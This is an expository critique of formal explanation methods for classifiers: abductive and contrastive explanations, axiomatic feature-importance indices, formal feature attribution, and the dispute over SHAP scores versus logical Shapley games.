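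Amgoud and Cooper count three of the types as new: global sufficient reasons and both sceptical types. But global sufficient reasons are not new when there are only two classes. In that case, a set of values that rules out a refusal also guarantees an approval, so these reasons are the sufficient reasons for the other class, which the 2022 paper had already characterised.

Computing an explanation is usually hard, and the one easy case is not very useful. If all features are yes/no, one can look for a sceptical sufficient reason by changing every feature at once. If the class changes, the new input is a sceptical sufficient reason, and if it doesn't, none exists. For the refused applicant, this method changes all four answers, although changing Credit alone would be enough.

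The paper concludes that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. This conclusion is based on research showing that people generally prefer short explanations, and the five types were not tested on users. A shorter explanation can leave out what the user needs. "Your income was too low" is shorter than a list of incomes that would qualify, but an applicant would probably want to know how much income is required.

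Amgoud and Cooper call CXps "of no use to a human user" when features have more than two values, because a CXp doesn't give the new values. This is too harsh, since the witness supplies them.

### Which axioms are open to dispute

The impossibility theorems show that a sample-based explainer that satisfies Feasibility can't also satisfy all three of Success, Coherence and Irreducibility. Amgoud and colleagues would give up Irreducibility. They argue that legislators want people affected by a decision to get an explanation, which supports Success, and that explanations shouldn't be wrong, which supports Coherence. Including some unnecessary conditions seems a smaller fault than giving a wrong explanation or none.

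Giving up Irreducibility is the right choice, but a better argument for it is that the axiom requires a row in the sample that shows why each condition is needed, and the sample may not contain one. Suppose a classifier returns 0 exactly when its two yes/no features agree, and the sample contains only (0, 0) and (0, 1). The true AXp of (0, 0) contains both features, but it violates Irreducibility because no row in the sample shows that x₁ matters. An explainer that computes ordinary AXps over the whole feature space satisfies Success, Coherence and Strong Irreducibility together, so these goals conflict only when the explainer has to rely on a sample.

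Success is a weak requirement by itself. The trivial explainer, which repeats the whole application back to the applicant, satisfies both Success and Coherence. An explanation with 14 of 16 features isn't much better. If legislators want people to understand decisions, requiring only that some explanation exist isn't enough.

Coherence is harder to reject, because two contradictory rules can't both be true of the same classifier. But some contradictions never matter in practice. The explanations "gives milk" and "has feathers" conflict only on animals that have both features, and no such animals exist. Adding a constraint that rules out those animals removes the conflict and lets both explanations stay short. Amgoud and colleagues suggest using such constraints in future work. However, a constraint learned from data could be false, and a false constraint would hide a real conflict.

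An explainer that satisfies both Monotonicity and Counter-Monotonicity gives the same explanations of v for every sample that contains v, because adding rows can neither remove nor create explanations. Each axiom sounds reasonable alone, but an explainer that learns from data should drop Monotonicity, since a new row can prove an old explanation false.

The axioms Explainability and Non-Triviality rule out empty explanations as uninformative, but an empty distance-restricted AXp shows that the classifier is robust near the instance.

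Feasibility allows an explanation to use only the values that the instance has. This excludes inflated explanations and space explanations, which are useful and keep the guarantee. The representation theorems for sample-based explainers therefore don't apply to them.

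## From sets of features to scores

Suppose the bank tells the loan applicant with four yeses that {Age, Purpose} explains the decision. The applicant can conclude that these two answers were enough but, as Biradar and colleagues point out, not much else. The applicant can't tell whether Credit and Bank had any bearing on the loan, or whether Age mattered more than Credit. Good credit was enough by itself, so Credit is arguably more important than Age or Purpose, even though it isn't in the explanation.

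The complete list, {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}, would answer these questions, but such lists can be very long. Biradar and colleagues therefore use an aggregator, a function that computes one score per feature from the instance's AXps alone.

### Three aggregators

Write A for the set of all AXps of an instance, and Aᵢ for those that contain feature i. Biradar and colleagues propose three scores:

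- The **Holler-Packel index** is |Aᵢ|, the number of AXps that contain i.
- The **Deegan-Packel index** is the sum of 1/|X| over the AXps X in Aᵢ. Each AXp has one point, which its features share equally.
- The **Responsibility index** is the largest 1/|X| among the AXps X in Aᵢ, or 0 if Aᵢ is empty. Only the smallest AXp that contains i counts.

The table gives the scores for the loan and for an input whose five features are all yes, given to a classifier that computes x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅)). The AXps of that input are {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}.

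| Example | Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Credit, Bank (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan | Age, Purpose (each) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Five features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five features | 2 | 3 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Five features | 3, 4, 5 (each) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the loan example, the Holler-Packel index gives all four features the same score, so it does not capture the difference between Credit and Age that motivated the work. In the five-feature example, the two counting indices rank feature 2 first, while Responsibility ranks feature 1 first.

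Responsibility seems to score feature 1 correctly, since that feature's value guarantees the class whatever the values of the other four. Feature 2 gets its high count from having three interchangeable partners, and the number of partners depends on the form's design. If a single feature recorded whether any of x₃, x₄ and x₅ is yes, the decisions would be the same, but feature 2's Holler-Packel score would fall from 3 to 1 and its Deegan-Packel score from 3/2 to 1/2. However, Responsibility considers only the smallest AXp containing each feature, so it can't distinguish feature 2 from feature 3. Biradar and colleagues decline to recommend any one index over the others.

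### What the axioms decide

Biradar and colleagues justify each index by a list of axioms that no other aggregator satisfies. The two counting indices share three axioms:

- **Symmetry:** renumbering the features doesn't affect their scores.
- **Null Feature:** a feature that is in no AXp scores 0.
- **Minimal Monotonicity:** if every AXp that contains feature i in one problem is also an AXp in another problem, then i scores at least as much in the second. If i has exactly the same AXps in both, it has the same score in both.

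A fourth axiom, efficiency, fixes the total of the scores. This total is |A|, the number of AXps, for the Deegan-Packel index and |A₁| + … + |Aₘ|, the sum of the AXps' sizes, for the Holler-Packel index.

The proof that only the Deegan-Packel index satisfies its four axioms is by induction on the number of AXps.

1. Suppose there is only one AXp, X. Features outside X score 0 by Null Feature. Features in X have equal scores by Symmetry, and the scores sum to 1 by efficiency, so each is 1/|X|.
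2. Suppose there are several AXps, and feature i is in some of them but not all. Take another classifier and instance whose AXps are exactly those in Aᵢ. This problem has fewer AXps, so by the induction hypothesis i has its Deegan-Packel score there. By Minimal Monotonicity, it has the same score in the original problem.
3. The only features left are those in every AXp. Symmetry makes their scores equal, and efficiency then determines what they are.

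The Holler-Packel proof is the same except for the total. In step 1, the scores sum to |X| instead of 1, so each feature in X scores 1.

The efficiency axiom may therefore assume the result it is used to prove, and for the Holler-Packel index it plainly does. That index's version of the axiom requires the scores to add up to the Holler-Packel total, which nobody would ask for without already having the index in mind. The same proof would work for any rule that gives each feature w(k) points for every AXp of size k that contains it, as long as no w(k) is negative and the efficiency axiom sets the total to match. With w(k) = k, it would "uniquely justify" an index that rewards features for being in long explanations. The Deegan-Packel total is easier to defend, because one point per explanation is a natural convention. But choosing between the two indices still means choosing a total, and the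 other three axioms don't help with that choice.

The scores cannot always total 1 under the other axioms, although that would be the obvious choice for shares of importance. If {1, 2} is the only AXp, features 1 and 2 score 1/2 each. If {3, 4} is also an AXp, Minimal Monotonicity keeps the scores of features 1 and 2 at 1/2 or more. The same argument applies to features 3 and 4, so the total is at least 2.

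Responsibility has a different set of axioms. It satisfies Symmetry and Null Feature, and its version of monotonicity compares only the size of the smallest AXp that contains a feature. Unit Efficiency gives a score of 1 to a feature whose only AXp is the feature alone. Contraction says that if we merge several relevant features into one, the merged feature scores at most the sum of their scores, and exactly that sum if together they form the smallest AXp containing each of them. In the loan example, merging Age and Purpose gives a feature that is sufficient alone and scores 1, which equals 1/2 + 1/2. This is the most informative of the three theorems because its axioms don't simply restate the index.

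### Formal feature attribution

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, independently proposed almost the same scores. Their formal feature attribution (FFA) is the share of AXps that contain a feature:

ffa(i) = |Aᵢ| / |A|

A weighted version of FFA divides each explanation's contribution by its size |A|, as the Deegan-Packel score does. In the loan example, every feature has an FFA of 1/3, while the weighted scores are 1/3 for Credit and Bank and 1/6 for Age and Purpose.

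Biradar and colleagues write that these scores correspond "exactly" to their indices. The two versions do rank the features of one instance in the same order, because all the scores are divided by the same number, but they don't satisfy the same axioms. Weighted FFA always sums to 1, so by the impossibility result it must violate Minimal Monotonicity. For example, adding {3, 4} to a list of AXps that contains only {1, 2} lowers feature 1's score from 1/2 to 1/4, although feature 1 still belongs only to {1, 2}. Someone who compares a feature's scores for two customers can therefore reach different conclusions with the two versions.

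Yu and colleagues illustrate FFA with a boosted-tree model that predicts a low income for a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works in sales for at most 40 hours a week. The prediction has two AXps, {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}, so Education has an FFA of 1, and Hours and Status each have an FFA of 1/2. LIME and SHAP both give a non-zero score to Relationship, which is in neither AXp, and neither ranks Education highest.

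Exact FFA requires the complete list of AXps, so Yu and colleagues stop the MARCO-style algorithm early and calculate the shares from the AXps found so far. They get better estimates when the algorithm searches for CXps. It proposes sets that share a feature with every AXp on the list, and tests whether each set is a CXp. Early in the run most proposals fail, and each failure yields a new AXp among the features outside the proposed set. The new AXp leaves out at least one feature of every earlier one, so the AXps found this way tend to be varied.

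Later in the run, most proposals succeed and new AXps become rare. The method in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts by searching for CXps and switches to AXps when the rate of new AXps drops. Neither method guarantees how close an estimate is to the exact value. If we stopped the loan run after finding {Credit} and {Bank}, the estimated FFA of Age would be 0 even though Age is relevant.

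The hitting-set theorem makes it possible to calculate FFA from a list of only the CXps, which are often easier to find than the AXps, but Yu and colleagues prove that this calculation is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in a class of counting problems, so it probably has no efficient solution. It is #P-hard even if every CXp has only two features. In that case, we can draw the features as points and the CXps as lines between them. The AXps are then the minimal sets of points that touch every line, called minimal covers, and counting the minimal covers of a graph is known to be #P-complete.

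Computing FFA would let us count a graph's minimal covers. Suppose we add a new point to a graph with N minimal covers and join it to all the others. Only one minimal cover of the new graph leaves out the new point, because any cover without it must contain every old point. Each of the others consists of the new point and a minimal cover of the old graph, so there are N of them. The new point's FFA is therefore N/(N + 1), from which we can calculate N.

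The published proof uses a more complicated graph, made of two copies of the original, and one step of the proof is wrong. That step assumes that every minimal cover of the combined graph contains a minimal cover of the first copy and nothing else from that copy. This is false when the original graph is a line of three points and the construction starts from an end point. The theorem still holds, because the proof with the simpler graph doesn't use that step.

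*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) extends FFA from classifiers with a fixed set of features to finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. In one example, the symbols are moves through a maze, and the automaton rejects a 13-move path that fails to reach the exit. The rejection has eight AXps: {13}, {8, 9}, {8, 10}, {10, 11}, {9, 11}, {7, 11}, {11, 12} and {8, 11}. Move 11 is in five of them, so it has the highest FFA, 0.625. Move 13 has an FFA of only 0.125, the joint lowest among the relevant moves, even though no 13-move path ending with that move can reach the exit.

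Cuartas Granada and colleagues call FFA an "unbiased" measure of influence. It is unbiased in that it doesn't depend on which AXp the solver found first, but its ranking does depend on a decision to count explanations regardless of their size. By contrast, Responsibility would put move 13 first with a score of 1 and give every other relevant move 1/2.

Listing all the explanations was often feasible in their tests. The runs that finished took about 20 seconds on average, though around 1,000 maze problems reached the ten-minute limit. The scores may also be less convenient to read than a single AXp, since Izza and colleagues observe that the features with a non-zero FFA are usually much more numerous than those in one AXp.

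### Classifiers built to hide a bias

Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on classifiers designed to fool LIME and SHAP, using an attack that Slack and others published in 2020. LIME and SHAP query the classifier on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The attacker's classifier checks whether each input looks real. It classifies real-looking inputs using only a sensitive feature, such as race, and the rest using harmless features, so that the explanations from LIME and SHAP are based mostly on harmless behaviour.

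On Compas, the sensitive feature was race, and the harmless features were two artificial ones. On German Credit, they were gender and the loan rate as a percentage of income. Biradar and colleagues listed every AXp of each test input with MARCO and recorded how often the sensitive feature came first:

| Dataset and attack | The attacked tool | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
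| Compas, attack on LIME | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Compas, attack on SHAP | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| German Credit, attack on LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, attack on SHAP | 0% | 93% | 87% | 87% |

According to Biradar and colleagues, the classifier treated the remaining inputs as unreal, so the sensitive feature didn't determine its output for them. The 41.6% also overstates how well SHAP does. When they repeated that experiment with ten random seeds, SHAP ranked race first for only 24% of inputs on average.

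Responsibility's lead over the other two indices comes largely from ties. In the Compas attack on LIME, responsibility ranked race first for 92.1% of inputs and each artificial feature first for 60.1%, so race shared first place with an artificial feature for at least 52% of inputs. The other two indices ranked an artificial feature first for only 15.7%. An auditor would learn more from those two indices here, because they usually single out race.

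The experiment is good evidence that scores based on AXps resist this attack, as expected of a method that analyses the whole classifier instead of querying it. It doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that the indices are "more robust and reliable" than LIME and SHAP, because nobody tried to design a classifier that fools the indices. One possible design would exploit the weakness in the five-feature example by adding interchangeable partners to a harmless feature to raise its count.

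### Shapley values for a logical game

To define the Shapley values that SHAP uses, we need a game, which consists of a set of players N and a characteristic function v that gives a value to every subset of the players. With m players, the Shapley value of player i is

Sv(i) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

If the players join one at a time in a random order, player i's Shapley value is the average change in v when i joins.

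The scores depend entirely on v. Létoffé and colleagues define a game in which v(S) is 1 if S is a weak AXp and 0 otherwise. When features are added one at a time, in any order, exactly one of them turns the set into a weak AXp. A feature's score is the share of orders in which it does so.

The loan's four features can be ordered in 24 ways. Credit completes a sufficient set if it comes before Bank and before at least one of Age and Purpose. It comes before Bank in 12 orders, but in two of those it comes third, after Age and Purpose. That leaves 10, so Credit scores 10/24 = 5/12, and so does Bank. Age completes a sufficient set only if Purpose comes first and Age second, which happens in two orders, so Age and Purpose score 1/12 each. Credit scores five times as much as Age here, but only twice as much under Deegan-Packel and Responsibility, and the two score equally under Holler-Packel.

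In the five-feature example, the Shapley value is 0.55 for feature 1, 0.30 for feature 2 and 0.05 for each of the others. It ranks feature 1 first, as Responsibility does, but unlike Responsibility it also ranks feature 2 above the other three. In the maze, it gives about 0.41 to move 13 and 0.24 to move 11, which reverses FFA's order.

The loan game is mathematically the same as a committee in which Credit and Bank can each pass a motion alone, while Age and Purpose have to vote together to pass one. Political scientists have used such games since the 1950s to measure how much power a voting rule gives each member. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) defines its game so that the score becomes an instance of the Shapley-Shubik index, the best known of these measures. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, which also measure voting power, consider only coalitions with no unnecessary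 members. The choice of index for voters can be argued from which coalitions are likely to form, but features don't form coalitions, so voting theory gives little reason to prefer one index for classifiers.

Biradar and colleagues exclude the Shapley value from their aggregators because its formula uses sets other than AXps. This reason isn't convincing for the logical game, where a set is sufficient exactly when it contains an AXp, so the list of AXps determines v for every set and therefore every score. Minimal Monotonicity does exclude the Shapley value, because Shapley scores sum to 1. If {Credit} were the applicant's only AXp, Credit would score 1 instead of 5/12.

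In the logical game, unlike in SHAP's, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, while a relevant one does so in at least one ordering, where the only features before it are the other members of one of its AXps. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no negative contribution can cancel out this positive one. The scores also stay the same if we change the numbers that stand for the classes or replace them with names.

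### The dispute over SHAP and relevance

In SHAP's game, v(S) is the expected output of the model when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random. Létoffé and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a model that has two yes/no features and a third feature with the values 0, 1 and 2. Whenever x₁ = 1, the output is 1. On the six inputs with x₁ = 0, the output is 7 once, 4 once and 0 four times. For the instance (1, 1, 2), with output 1, the only AXp is {1}, so features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. With all inputs equally likely, the expected outputs are:

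| Features fixed | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 17/12 | 1 | 5/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Feature 1's SHAP score is a weighted sum of the changes it makes when it joins ∅, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}:

1/3 × (−5/12) + 1/6 × (−2/3) + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0

The same calculation gives 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3. Both irrelevant features therefore have nonzero scores, while feature 1, the only relevant feature, scores 0. In the logical game, feature 1 scores 1 and the others score 0.

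The example is a weaker objection to SHAP if the outputs are only class labels. Feature 1 scores zero only because of the particular numbers 7 and 4, and relabelling 7 as 6 would raise its score to 0.056. People who use SHAP on a classifier usually explain the score of one class, not an average of class labels. If we assign 1 to the predicted class and 0 to every other class, the SHAP scores are 0.5, 0 and 0, which agree with relevance.

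But this defence doesn't work for SHAP in general. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features from four upwards, some function with outputs 0 and 1 gives an irrelevant feature the largest absolute score. Létoffé and colleagues also have examples with real-valued outputs. One is the two-feature model from the discussion of tolerances, which outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1, 3/2 on (0, 1) and −1/2 on (0, 0). For the instance (1, 1), the SHAP scores are 0 and 0.25, although {1} is the only AXp if outputs have to match exactly. They construct similar examples with continuous models. However, with a tolerance of δ = 1/2, {2} is also an AXp of the two-feature model, so feature 2's non-zero score is no longer an error.

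A more fundamental defence is that SHAP measures a feature's contribution to the expected output and was never meant to measure relevance. The loan example shows why someone might want such a measure. For the refused applicant who is over 20 and answered no to everything else, age is irrelevant to the refusal. But with all inputs equally likely, its SHAP score is about +0.06, while Purpose has −0.23 and Credit and Bank have −0.32 each. The positive score is sensible because being over 20 makes approval more likely when the other answers are unknown, although this applicant's other three answers outweigh it.

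*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to this defence that it is hard to imagine any meaning for the scores that wouldn't mislead a human decision-maker. It also quotes a claim from early work on Shapley values in explainability that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects an appeal to the sign of the score as well, arguing that an irrelevant feature plays no part in changing the prediction either.

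The critics are right that a SHAP score doesn't show whether a prediction depends on a feature. A score of 0 is especially misleading, because it can result from large effects that cancel out, as with feature 1 in the three-feature model. But "refutation" is too strong. In the axiom behind the quoted claim, a feature has no influence if fixing it never changes the expected output, whatever else we fix. Fixing age can change the expected output, so its non-zero score is consistent with the axiom. The examples do refute the common habit of reading a score of 0 as "doesn't matter" and a high score as "decided this case".

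Létoffé and colleagues go further and argue that the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP ought to be reassessed. SHAP's defenders often point to its popularity, and one paper that Létoffé and colleagues quote reports more than 34,000 citations as of May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues correctly answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour. Whether a study needs to be reassessed depends on whether it used the scores to describe expected outputs or to identify the features that a decision depended on. Marques-Silva locates the flaw in SHAP's choice of game, not in Shapley values, so he and his colleagues kept the formula and replaced the game.

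### nuSHAP and how far it disagrees with SHAP

Létoffé and colleagues describe a tool, nuSHAP, that estimates the Shapley values of the logical game. It draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a sufficient set. For complex models, it tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, as the sample-based explainers do.

They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, using 50 test inputs from each (20 for the MNIST images of handwritten digits). The models were logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a convolutional network. To make the comparison fair, they recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave the same ones to nuSHAP. They ordered SHAP's scores both by value and by absolute value, and used rank-biased overlap to measure how well each order matched nuSHAP's. This measure is a weighted sum of the shares of features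 that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on up to the top five, with the weight halving at each step. With these settings, identical rankings score about 0.97, or 0.94 if there are only four features.

Létoffé and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. *The Explanation Game* draws the same conclusion. The table compares the mean overlap on five datasets with the average overlap of two unrelated random rankings, calculated from the definition of the measure.

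| Dataset (features) | Model | Mean overlap, SHAP's two orders | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | decision tree | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Mux6 (6) | decision tree | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Spambase (57) | nearest neighbours | 0.41, 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Adult (14) | logistic regression | 0.31, 0.37 | 0.13 |
| MNIST (784) | convolutional network | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.002 |

On the other six datasets, the means range from 0.05 to 0.53. The agreement is close on Iris, partial on most of the other datasets, and absent on MNIST. On Spambase, it is more than ten times what chance would give. The overlap also varies widely between inputs in the same dataset. On Adult, it ranged from 0.05 for one input to 0.96, almost a perfect match, for another.

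A fairer conclusion is that the two tools often disagree about which features matter most, and that users can't predict when. This is still a serious problem for anyone who reads SHAP's ranking as a ranking by relevance. But the disagreement doesn't show which tool is wrong about the model, because nuSHAP's guarantees cover only the sampled inputs.

Estimation error may also partly explain the result for MNIST. nuSHAP's scores sum to 1, so the average score of a pixel is 1/784, or about 0.0013. Létoffé and colleagues allowed an error of 0.0015, which is larger than this average, so nuSHAP can rank pixels reliably only if a few of them score well above it.

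Users have little reason to prefer either tool for its speed. nuSHAP was faster on six of the 11 datasets, including MNIST, where it took 49 seconds per image on average and SHAP took 281. On the other five it was slower, but never took more than three seconds.
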